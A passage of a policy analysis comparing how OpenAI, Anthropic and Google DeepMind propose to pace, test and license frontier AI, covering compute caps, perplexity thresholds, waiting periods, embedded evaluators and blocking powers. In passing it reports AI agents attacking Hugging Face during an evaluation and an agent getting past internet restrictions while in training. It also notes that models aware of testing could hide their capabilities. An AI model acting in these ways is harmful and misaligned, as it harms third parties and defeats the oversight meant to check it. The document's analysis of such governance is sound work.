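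A cap on yearly growth is harder to judge because its effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and a law then limits them to doubling. After two years, the largest run would be 4 times as large as at the start, instead of 25 times. Starting from the estimate for Grok 4, it would use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 1.25 × 10²⁸. Developers would need about four years and eight months to reach the size they would otherwise have reached in two years.

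That delay of two years and eight months doesn't account for gains in efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, and the table adds this improvement to the growth in computing power. All the rates are illustrative.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Combined progress in two years without the law | Time to make the same progress under the law | Delay |
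|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25-fold | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 3-fold | 225-fold | 3 years | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 2,500-fold | 2 years 7 months | 7 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the delay the law would achieve. One of Amodei's reasons in 2026 for wanting a slower pace is that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better algorithms. If he is right, a growth cap would be least effective when he thinks the world would need it most. The research restrictions in the Scher draft would address this weakness, but they are far more intrusive than counting operations in a data centre.

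### OpenAI: from a limit on growth to a limit on distance

OpenAI suggested growth limits twice in 2023. It first suggested limiting the growth of computing power in its statement on AGI. In that statement, it also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale, which amounts to a compute threshold for reporting.

The second suggestion came that May from Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, who later left to found SSI. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", backed by a new international organisation. The three men compared this organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new organisation would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing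 power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed its systems. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the idea workable.

They also argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. But an agency that enforces a growth limit also needs to find every large training run in the world to know whether anyone has exceeded the limit, so it needs much of the same monitoring. A complete stop would still be harder to police, because a developer who cheated would gain more and inspectors would have to look for smaller runs. The argument counts against a halt only to the extent that a halt is harder to police than a growth limit.

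In November 2026 Altman and Brockman made a different proposal, for "evolving limits" on the gap between superintelligence and people. They argued that humans might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and said it was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

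A limit on yearly growth starts to slow developers in its first year, whereas a limit on the distance between AI and people has no effect until a model comes near it, and it could be set so high that none ever does. OpenAI's second principle partly answers this objection, as it would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

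#### Measuring with perplexity

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the scale for a series of thresholds. Its chief scientist made the detailed case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a week before Altman and Brockman's statement. Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a very large model to predict data, and that researchers should therefore track how well models predict.

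To measure a model's perplexity, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and goes through it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, recording the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. The model's perplexity on the passage is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, while a perfect predictor would score 1. A perplexity of 2.83 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

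OpenAI mostly uses the logarithm of this number, which is about 1.04 in the example with the usual natural logarithm. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. A later model scored about 0.76 and began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50 per cent.

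He does not claim to know what those abilities will be. OpenAI did not foresee which skills would appear at the earlier levels, and he concedes that the company may not be testing for the next ones. Perplexity can therefore show that a model has moved beyond familiar levels, but not whether it can build a weapon or deceive its operators.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to an initial limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting an industry standard that specifies both the limit and the milestone. He leaves the limit's exact value to that standard.

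Laboratories can't yet compare their scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models from different laboratories could each have a total prediction error of 80 on the same passage. If the first laboratory's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second's divides it into 125, the first model scores 0.80 per token and the second scores 0.64. The second model's score would be past the range that worries Pachocki, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

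Developers could remove this distortion by dividing the error by the number of characters, but they would still need to agree on a test text. OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own code, which its rivals presumably do not have. A text that everyone could download might end up in training data. The mix of training data matters too, since a company that trains heavily on code will do well on a test made of code without necessarily being ahead in biology.

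More seriously, perplexity measures only the base model, before the training that turns it into a product. *OpenAI предложила общий показатель для измерения прогресса ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that teaching a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its problem-solving without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows how low perplexity could go on real data, either.

Perplexity still has an advantage over counting operations. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a better algorithm lowers perplexity while leaving the operation count unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but calls it much better than computing power alone. Mowshowitz thinks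 it is a good candidate for one measure among several, and he thanks OpenAI for publishing the figures to its own real disadvantage. Competitors can now see how far OpenAI's pretraining has come, and the company's willingness to accept that makes the proposal more credible as a sign of intent.

### Anthropic: from three steps to a speed limit

The first step of Amodei's September plan addressed the problem of checking by having each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not insist on that order, and he expected some steps to be much harder than others.

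#### Embedded evaluators

A company's rivals can't see whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. An evaluator who works inside the company can check when a training run started, how large it was and whether staff are using a new model to build its successor. Amodei calls placing evaluators inside companies the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and would report incidents. Because laws take time to pass, he also thinks companies should set standards together in the meantime, and that permanent evaluators would make this easier, according to The Indian Express.

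Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and has begun working with evaluators, but its practice seems to fall short of its promise. Mowshowitz praises both Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says that neither gives them the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to verify limits. A company's most valuable secrets include its methods for training better models with less computing power, and an evaluator who can't see those methods will find it hard to tell how fast the company is advancing.

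Evaluators inside American companies also can't confirm what happens in China. They could support an agreement among American companies, but one that included China would need inspectors whom both governments trusted.

#### A wait before AI improves AI

The November essay turned the plan into principles for legislation, two of which limit pace. One is the legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to significantly more capable frontier models. UA.News reports that the responsible agency could extend the period considerably and that there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. The wait would give human researchers time to study the new model before it influenced the next (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The technology commentator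 Parekh (*AI*, 2026) believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier laboratory to ask for such a government speed limit.

The rule sets a minimum time for each generation, which a limit on computing power can't do. If AI systems did all the work of designing and training their successors, and did it almost instantly, a 60-day wait would limit a developer to about six generations a year and a 90-day wait to about four. While people still do much of the work and a new generation takes months anyway, the wait slows a company less. The rule would automatically become more restrictive as AI took over more of the research.

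Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. It will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. If research were instant, a 14-day delay would still allow 26 generations of models a year. A company would also want to spend part of those two weeks testing the model even without the rule, so the rule may delay its research by less than 14 days.

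A reasonable explanation for the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a law would make every American developer wait equally. But Parekh notes that Amodei describes his company's voluntary steps, including the 14-day rule and the delay to its next pretraining run, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could end the rule whenever it chose.

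Both versions leave room for evasion. A developer could release several modest improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and never trigger the legal wait. It could also keep using its previous model, which might be nearly as good at research. The exception for safety work raises a harder problem, because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that discussing safety and capability separately was a false dichotomy, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Someone, probably an evaluator with enough access to understand the experiments, would have to decide which ones counted as safety work.

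#### The choice between compute and capability

Amodei's last principle concerns the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. According to UA.News, he describes two ways a law could control it. One would limit the computing power companies devote to expanding AI capabilities. The other would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach a certain capability level without appropriate safety measures. He prefers the second and would let the responsible agency set the levels.

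Unlike the cap in the Scher draft, the compute option that he passes over would limit the total computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, while leaving the company free to serve customers and do safety research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a similar but more selective approach. They suggest that governments define when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If developers reached that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they worry about clumsy regulation.

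Compute appeals to regulators largely because an inspector can count the operations in a data centre. A limit on spending by purpose loses much of that advantage, because the inspector would have to understand an experiment to tell whether it serves safety or capability.

Amodei's preference for capability thresholds predates November. In June Anthropic already wanted its compute threshold to be replaced eventually by one based on capability, and wanted the criteria reviewed at least once a year, because it expected dangerous models to need less and less computing power. This consistency makes it less likely that he chose capability thresholds in November merely to avoid a compute cap. But they also suit a company with Anthropic's view of itself, because they let a developer that can show good safeguards continue, while a fixed cap would make even the most careful developer stop at the same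 amount of computing power as everyone else.

### Export controls

Amodei does support one strict limit on computing power, which would apply in China. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Mowshowitz lists three measures before Congress that Amodei endorses: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

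Export controls restrict Anthropic's rivals and cost chip sellers money. They don't require Anthropic to use any less computing power, and they might even make chips easier for it to buy. Its support for them is therefore not evidence that it would accept a limit on its own training.

Export controls could still make such a limit easier to adopt. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer American lead would buy time to manage risks and strengthen the American position in international negotiations. Export controls and compute caps also both rely on the fact that frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to hold capabilities back. A government that learned to track chips to deny them to China would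 have learned part of what it needs to enforce a cap at home.

### Google DeepMind

Hassabis backed Amodei's September plan within hours, according to Parekh. The plan included limits on the rate of progress, so Hassabis seems to accept the general idea of such limits, but he gave his support before Amodei proposed the waiting period. Common Dreams judged the November proposal more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Google DeepMind's position on a compute cap, a limit on yearly growth and a waiting period is best recorded as unknown.

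Hassabis's objection to a long moratorium, that chips would keep improving, also applies to compute caps. If a cap restricted training but not chip production, each year more people could afford a forbidden training run and inspectors would have more places to check.

### Whether to limit capability or compute

The main argument for capability thresholds is that they target dangerous abilities directly. Two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different abilities. A compute cap blocks a large model that predicts protein shapes along with one that can hack into banks, and it allows a small model that a clever team has made dangerous. A cap also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they improved threefold a year, then after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ do today, so a ceiling set at 10²⁴ now would permit the equivalent of a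 training run larger than GPT-4's. Legislators would have to keep lowering the ceiling or restrict research too.

Defenders of a cap can accept all this and still prefer it, because an inspector can apply it before training begins, by calculating the size of the planned run from the number of chips and how long they will be used. Nobody can measure what a model can do until at least part of it exists, and by then some of the danger may exist too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the agent that got past the company's internet restrictions in September was still in training. A threshold that a developer checks only after training would have come too late to prevent either incident.

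A capability rule can take effect earlier if regulators write it that way. Amodei wants companies to assess risks when they begin training, and a regulator could require safeguards suited to the most capable model that the run might plausibly produce. Developers can also test unfinished versions during training. Perplexity may help with prediction, because developers can usually forecast a base model's score from smaller runs, but they can't forecast which abilities will come with that score, as Pachocki's account of GPT-4 and its successors shows. The regulator would have to decide how large a margin of error to allow, and a company eager to begin training would have good reason to argue for a small one.

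The two approaches also differ in how much trust they require. Counting operations requires access to the machines and honest records of what they did. A capability threshold requires a test that works, and Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware that they are being evaluated. A model that recognised a test could hide its capabilities. Even with a sound test, an agency would still have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the regulated companies employ many of the people qualified to make that judgement. Embedded evaluators would help if companies let them see enough.

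A law could combine a cap on the growth of computing power with capability thresholds. The cap would limit how far a developer could go if capability tests missed a danger, and the thresholds would catch dangerous models that stayed under the cap. OpenAI's 2023 proposal came close to this, since its international authority would have acted on either a computing power threshold or a capability threshold.

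Pessimists object that capability thresholds assume suitable safeguards will be available at each level. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an honest agency would at some point have to refuse permission and keep refusing, which would make the threshold a permanent ceiling. An agency under commercial or political pressure might instead accept weak evidence, so how much protection the rule gives depends on the standard of proof. Amodei leaves the thresholds to an agency that does not yet exist. Pachocki is a little more specific about the first limit. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

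## Licensing, mandatory testing and the power to block a release

The weakest rules for frontier AI require developers to publish documents, and the strictest forbid them to begin training without permission. The table lists seven rules from weakest to strictest, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on each as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Can it release the model if officials do nothing? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
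|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Explain how it tests for dangers and what it does about them | Yes | Supports | Supports |
| Incident reports | Tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong | Yes | Supports | Supports |
| Independent audit | Let outsiders check its safety work | Yes | Supports | Supports |
| Mandatory testing | Let outsiders test the model itself | Yes | Supports | Supports |
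| Blocking power | Hold back or withdraw a model that officials show to be dangerous | Yes | Supports (June 2026) | Opposes (June 2026) |
| Permission before release | Convince officials that the model is safe enough | No | Has not proposed it | Altman proposed it in 2023 and rejected it in 2025 |
| Permission before training | Convince officials before the training run starts | No | Has not proposed it, but would let the state block training (November 2026) | Altman's 2023 proposal could have covered it |

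Only a blocking power or a licensing law can keep a model off the market. Without one, a developer that publishes its plans, reports its incidents and passes its audits may still release any model. Mandatory testing produces better evidence but doesn't stop a release. A blocking power requires officials to show that the model is dangerous, whereas a licensing law requires the developer to show that it is safe.

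### When the tests are inconclusive

Suppose a law treats a model as too dangerous if it raises a beginner's chance of completing a key step towards a biological weapon by 25 percentage points or more. Evaluators set a harmless substitute task for 40 volunteers. Nine of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with six of the 20 who can't. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 30 to 45 per cent, but with so few volunteers the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 45. The model may therefore give a would-be terrorist no help, or it may exceed the law's threshold by a wide margin.

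A licensing authority would have to refuse this model, because the developer hasn't shown that the increase is below 25 points. Given the same evidence, an agency with only a blocking power would have to allow the release, because nobody has shown that the increase is above 25.

The choice between a licensing law and a blocking power also affects who wants better evidence. If the success rates stayed the same, evaluators would need about 180 volunteers in each group to show that the increase was below the limit. A licensing law gives the developer a strong reason to pay for this larger trial, since it can't sell the model until the trial is over. Under a blocking power, the developer can start selling immediately and may prefer not to find out whether the increase is below the limit.

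A larger trial wouldn't help with some dangers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. Tests for these will often be inconclusive, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

### OpenAI: from a licensing agency to tests without a veto

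In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, and that the agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He was more cautious in his written testimony, where he asked the government to consider "licensing or testing requirements", which would allow for required testing without licences.

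*Governance of superintelligence* followed six days later. It proposed an international authority that could restrict how widely a company deployed a system, which is a kind of blocking power. OpenAI also asked governments to exempt models below a significant capability threshold from such regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It thought the risks of the systems then on the market were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the strict rules it asked for would have applied to future models and not to the products it was selling.

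OpenAI's lobbying in Europe was consistent with this. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, one of its general-purpose models, was not in itself a high-risk system. The EU's AI Act imposes demanding requirements on high-risk systems. The lobbying shows what OpenAI asked for when a law was close to affecting its products. It came before Altman's testimony, so it does not show that he went back on his word.

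By 2025 OpenAI had turned against licensing. In March, Axios (2025) reported that the top AI companies had shifted their message from "begging for regulation" to explaining which policies would help them grow and beat China. In May, Altman testified before another Senate committee. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about requiring prior government approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

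OpenAI also tried to lighten the rules in California. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, made the case in a 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wanted the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

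#### The 2026 proposals

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) moved back towards binding rules. It proposes a mandatory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded and then decide for itself whether to release the model.

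OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it was short of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to test models. She counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submitted a model every three months and CAISI could finish one evaluation a month, CAISI would miss the deadline for 8 of the 20 models submitted each year.

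The proposal does give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, because federal agencies would use only frontier systems that had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that skipped evaluation would lose government contracts but could still release its model to the public. For the model with inconclusive tests, OpenAI's scheme would produce a public report of the uncertainty, and the company would then decide what to do.

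In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, which the company had once opposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not triggered any disclosure rule.

In September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for common testing requirements, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. He also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he does not ask for licensing or a power to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists a mandatory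 alignment test before deployment among the company's demands. Lehane describes such a test only as OpenAI's own practice, introduced for its Astra model before wider internal use.

OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers (Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026)).

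Lehane attributes OpenAI's support for bills it had not previously endorsed to "the recent jump in capabilities". That explains the move towards stricter rules in 2026, but not why Altman in 2025 rejected a rule much like the one he had proposed in 2023, when OpenAI's models were less capable. The change of administration in Washington is a more plausible reason for that rejection. Even after the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI was asking for weaker powers over developers than Altman had suggested in 2023.

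### Anthropic: transparency first

Anthropic first asked for disclosure, and asked for a power to block releases only in 2026. Amodei explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but not what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought a law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, while disclosure would give legislators the evidence they needed to write better laws later. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* accordingly presented its proposed standard as "a practical first step".

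Amodei defended this approach in June 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He called the ban "too blunt" and proposed a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, but he argued they might have less reason to do so as their models became more powerful.

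Anthropic then supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million, according to *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills in less than one month*. For the smallest company that must publish a framework, the maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

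A developer can also obey a disclosure law without disclosing much. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, so it already has one submission for the law and another "for real".

#### The June framework

Amodei decided in 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough. His main stated reason was that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. He wanted rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards.

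Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their models and, at least every six months, publish a report on the remaining risks. They would also regularly hire an independent evaluator with access to the most capable models and the unredacted report. The evaluator would publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Because companies might look for a lenient evaluator, the framework suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

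Under one set of options in the framework, a government agency could act against a developer on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

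The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use.

For the model with inconclusive tests, the agency's power would depend on why they were inconclusive. The agency could forbid the company's next releases if the company had rushed the evaluator, but it would have no ground to act if the evaluator had enough time and access and still could not say whether the model was dangerous. A developer would therefore have a reason to cooperate with the evaluation but not to wait for a clear answer.

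Amodei likens frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which American law regulates differently, and the framework most closely resembles the rules for cars. Airliners and drugs are subject to licensing, since the FAA must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Carmakers certify their own cars, and a regulator can order a recall if a car turns out to be unsafe. The framework likewise does not require an evaluator to finish examining each new model before release, and the only licences it mentions are for evaluators.

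Anthropic is also less definite about the blocking power than about the other duties. It offers the four grounds as a possible approach and says governments could begin with a "lighter-touch model". Still, Axios judged that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. Of the three companies that the lesser-evil argument mostly concerns, only Anthropic has published a detailed request for a power that could stop its own products. Its support for a leaked draft bill that would have restricted such a power raises doubts about how hard it would fight for one.

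#### The November extension

A model can do damage before any customer uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Amodei's November principles would therefore require a risk assessment before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally, according to Common Dreams. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. The capability thresholds in his principle on pacing would extend the power to block a release to cover training as well.

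This goes further than the June framework, but it may not amount to licensing. Amodei does not specify in his outline whether a developer that reaches one of the capability levels must stop until the agency has accepted its safeguards. If so, the developer needs permission to continue, and the rule is a licence for everything above that level. If the developer may continue until the agency finds its safeguards inadequate, the agency has only a blocking power. Amodei writes about requirements and the authority to block, but does not ask for prior approval of every frontier model. On the evidence so far, Anthropic supports a broad blocking power and has not endorsed licensing.

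### Google and Google DeepMind

Google opposed a licensing agency in 2023. In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the White House on technology policy, it favored a central technical body that would advise each sector's existing regulators, rather than what it called a "Department of AI".

Google DeepMind's researchers were more open to new institutions. That July, several of them worked with academics on *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which explored, among other ideas, an international organisation that would set safety standards and might monitor compliance. The paper committed neither company to supporting such a body. Hassabis has since argued for regulating frontier AI, but neither document shows whether Google DeepMind would accept an agency that could block its models.

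### Rules written too early

Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy when he warns about premature rules. He writes that a fixed list of requirements is likely to direct 95 per cent of compliance effort to things that matter very little and to miss some of the biggest risks. A company can correct its own policy quickly, but correcting a law may take years.

The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides of this argument. SB 53 did not require disclosure of an attack by a model still in testing, so the law missed an important risk, as one would expect from Amodei's argument. But because California already had a law, OpenAI could propose a specific amendment within weeks. If legislators had waited until the danger was clear, they would have had to write a new law.

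A licensing law can require the developer to show that the risk is acceptable without prescribing a fixed list of tests. The developer can then choose the evidence, since its engineers may know best how the model could fail. Such a law goes out of date more slowly, but it gives officials more discretion because they must decide which evidence is good enough.

Khan sees a different timing problem in OpenAI's proposal, under which the federal framework would replace state laws on the same risks once it took effect. Congress could remove the state laws quickly, but CAISI would need years to develop its methods, and in the meantime developers could face no working rules. Anthropic's framework reduces this danger by opposing federal preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's own proposals.

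Amodei expects that regulation may have to become much stricter, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material more than airplanes. He does not say what would show that this had happened, so a legislator can't tell whether his objection to stricter rules still applies.

### Protection for incumbents

Critics on the right and in the technology industry suspect the large developers of asking for rules that would keep out competitors. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, made a similar complaint about the November essay. He thinks that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let the incumbents write them and then shut others out (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With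 A Press Office*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that their proposals would cover only a handful of companies. Most start-ups are far below the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework. Khan accepts that narrow rules are easier on small firms but calls the audits and tests a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent. A government that wanted more competition could pay for the evaluations itself or recover the cost in proportion to revenue.

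Licensing would probably protect incumbents more than a blocking power would, because a newcomer has to wait for approval before it earns anything from its model, while an established company can keep earning from its existing products. But if OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep out rivals, it would have had good reason to keep asking for them in 2025. Altman's rejection of prior approval suggests that the company then expected licensing to hurt it more than having fewer rivals would help.

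Pessimists have less reason to worry about the number of competitors, because they want fewer companies to build frontier AI and a barrier to entry helps with that. For them the greater danger is that the incumbents will obtain rules too weak to stop anyone. In Khan's account, this could happen because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures and revise its standards as the technology changed. An agency that can change its standards at any time is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She recommends public consultation and a reasoned explanation for each change. Officials could also run the assessments themselves, which she thinks might be faster and more independent with so few laboratories to examine.

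### Abuse of the power

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that in February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from selling to the government, after the company objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for autonomous weapons. An administration with a general power to block models could have put much more pressure on the company.

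The June framework addresses the problem with three protections that legislators could combine. The first would require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, though in an emergency it could act first and let a court decide afterwards. The second would require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The third would let it act only on the four listed grounds, never on its own assessment of the risk.

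That last protection has a serious drawback. OpenAI points out in its June proposal that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no company can match. Under the restricted version of Anthropic's framework, officials who learned from secret sources that terrorists were using a model could not block it until the developer or an independent evaluator had assessed it and reached the same conclusion.

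Licensing is easier to abuse than a blocking power. An official who wants to punish a company can leave its application undecided under a licensing system, but under a blocking power has to name a violation and defend it, possibly in court. Legislators could set a deadline for licensing decisions, but they would then have to choose what happens if the agency misses it. If the model may go on sale, the rule has the weakness that Khan found in OpenAI's proposal, and an understaffed agency would let through models that nobody had properly examined. If the application counts as refused and the developer can appeal to a court, the developer still has to prove that its model is safe, but can do so before a judge.

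## Anthropic's draft federal bill as a test of its stated position

In autumn 2026, Anthropic turned its June framework into a draft federal bill and privately gave the text to a few congressional offices. The draft is a better test of the company's position than an essay because it specifies when the government could stop a model and which state laws the bill would preempt. It includes the blocking power Anthropic asked for in June, but with conditions that angered several advocates of strong AI laws.

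### From the June framework to the October draft

When Anthropic published the framework on 10 June, it also asked Congress not to block state AI regulation without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). President Trump was urging Congress to override state rules at the time.

Two days later, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had issued an export control directive, an order under the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic, the directive suspended all access to both models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

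Members of Congress were meanwhile writing their own bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June. A Los Angeles Times columnist judged the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal yet in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

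Politico revealed Anthropic's draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Critics soon had a leaked copy of the full text, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions on his blog, thezvi. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that parts of the draft were sensible but that passing it would leave the country less protected than existing law does.

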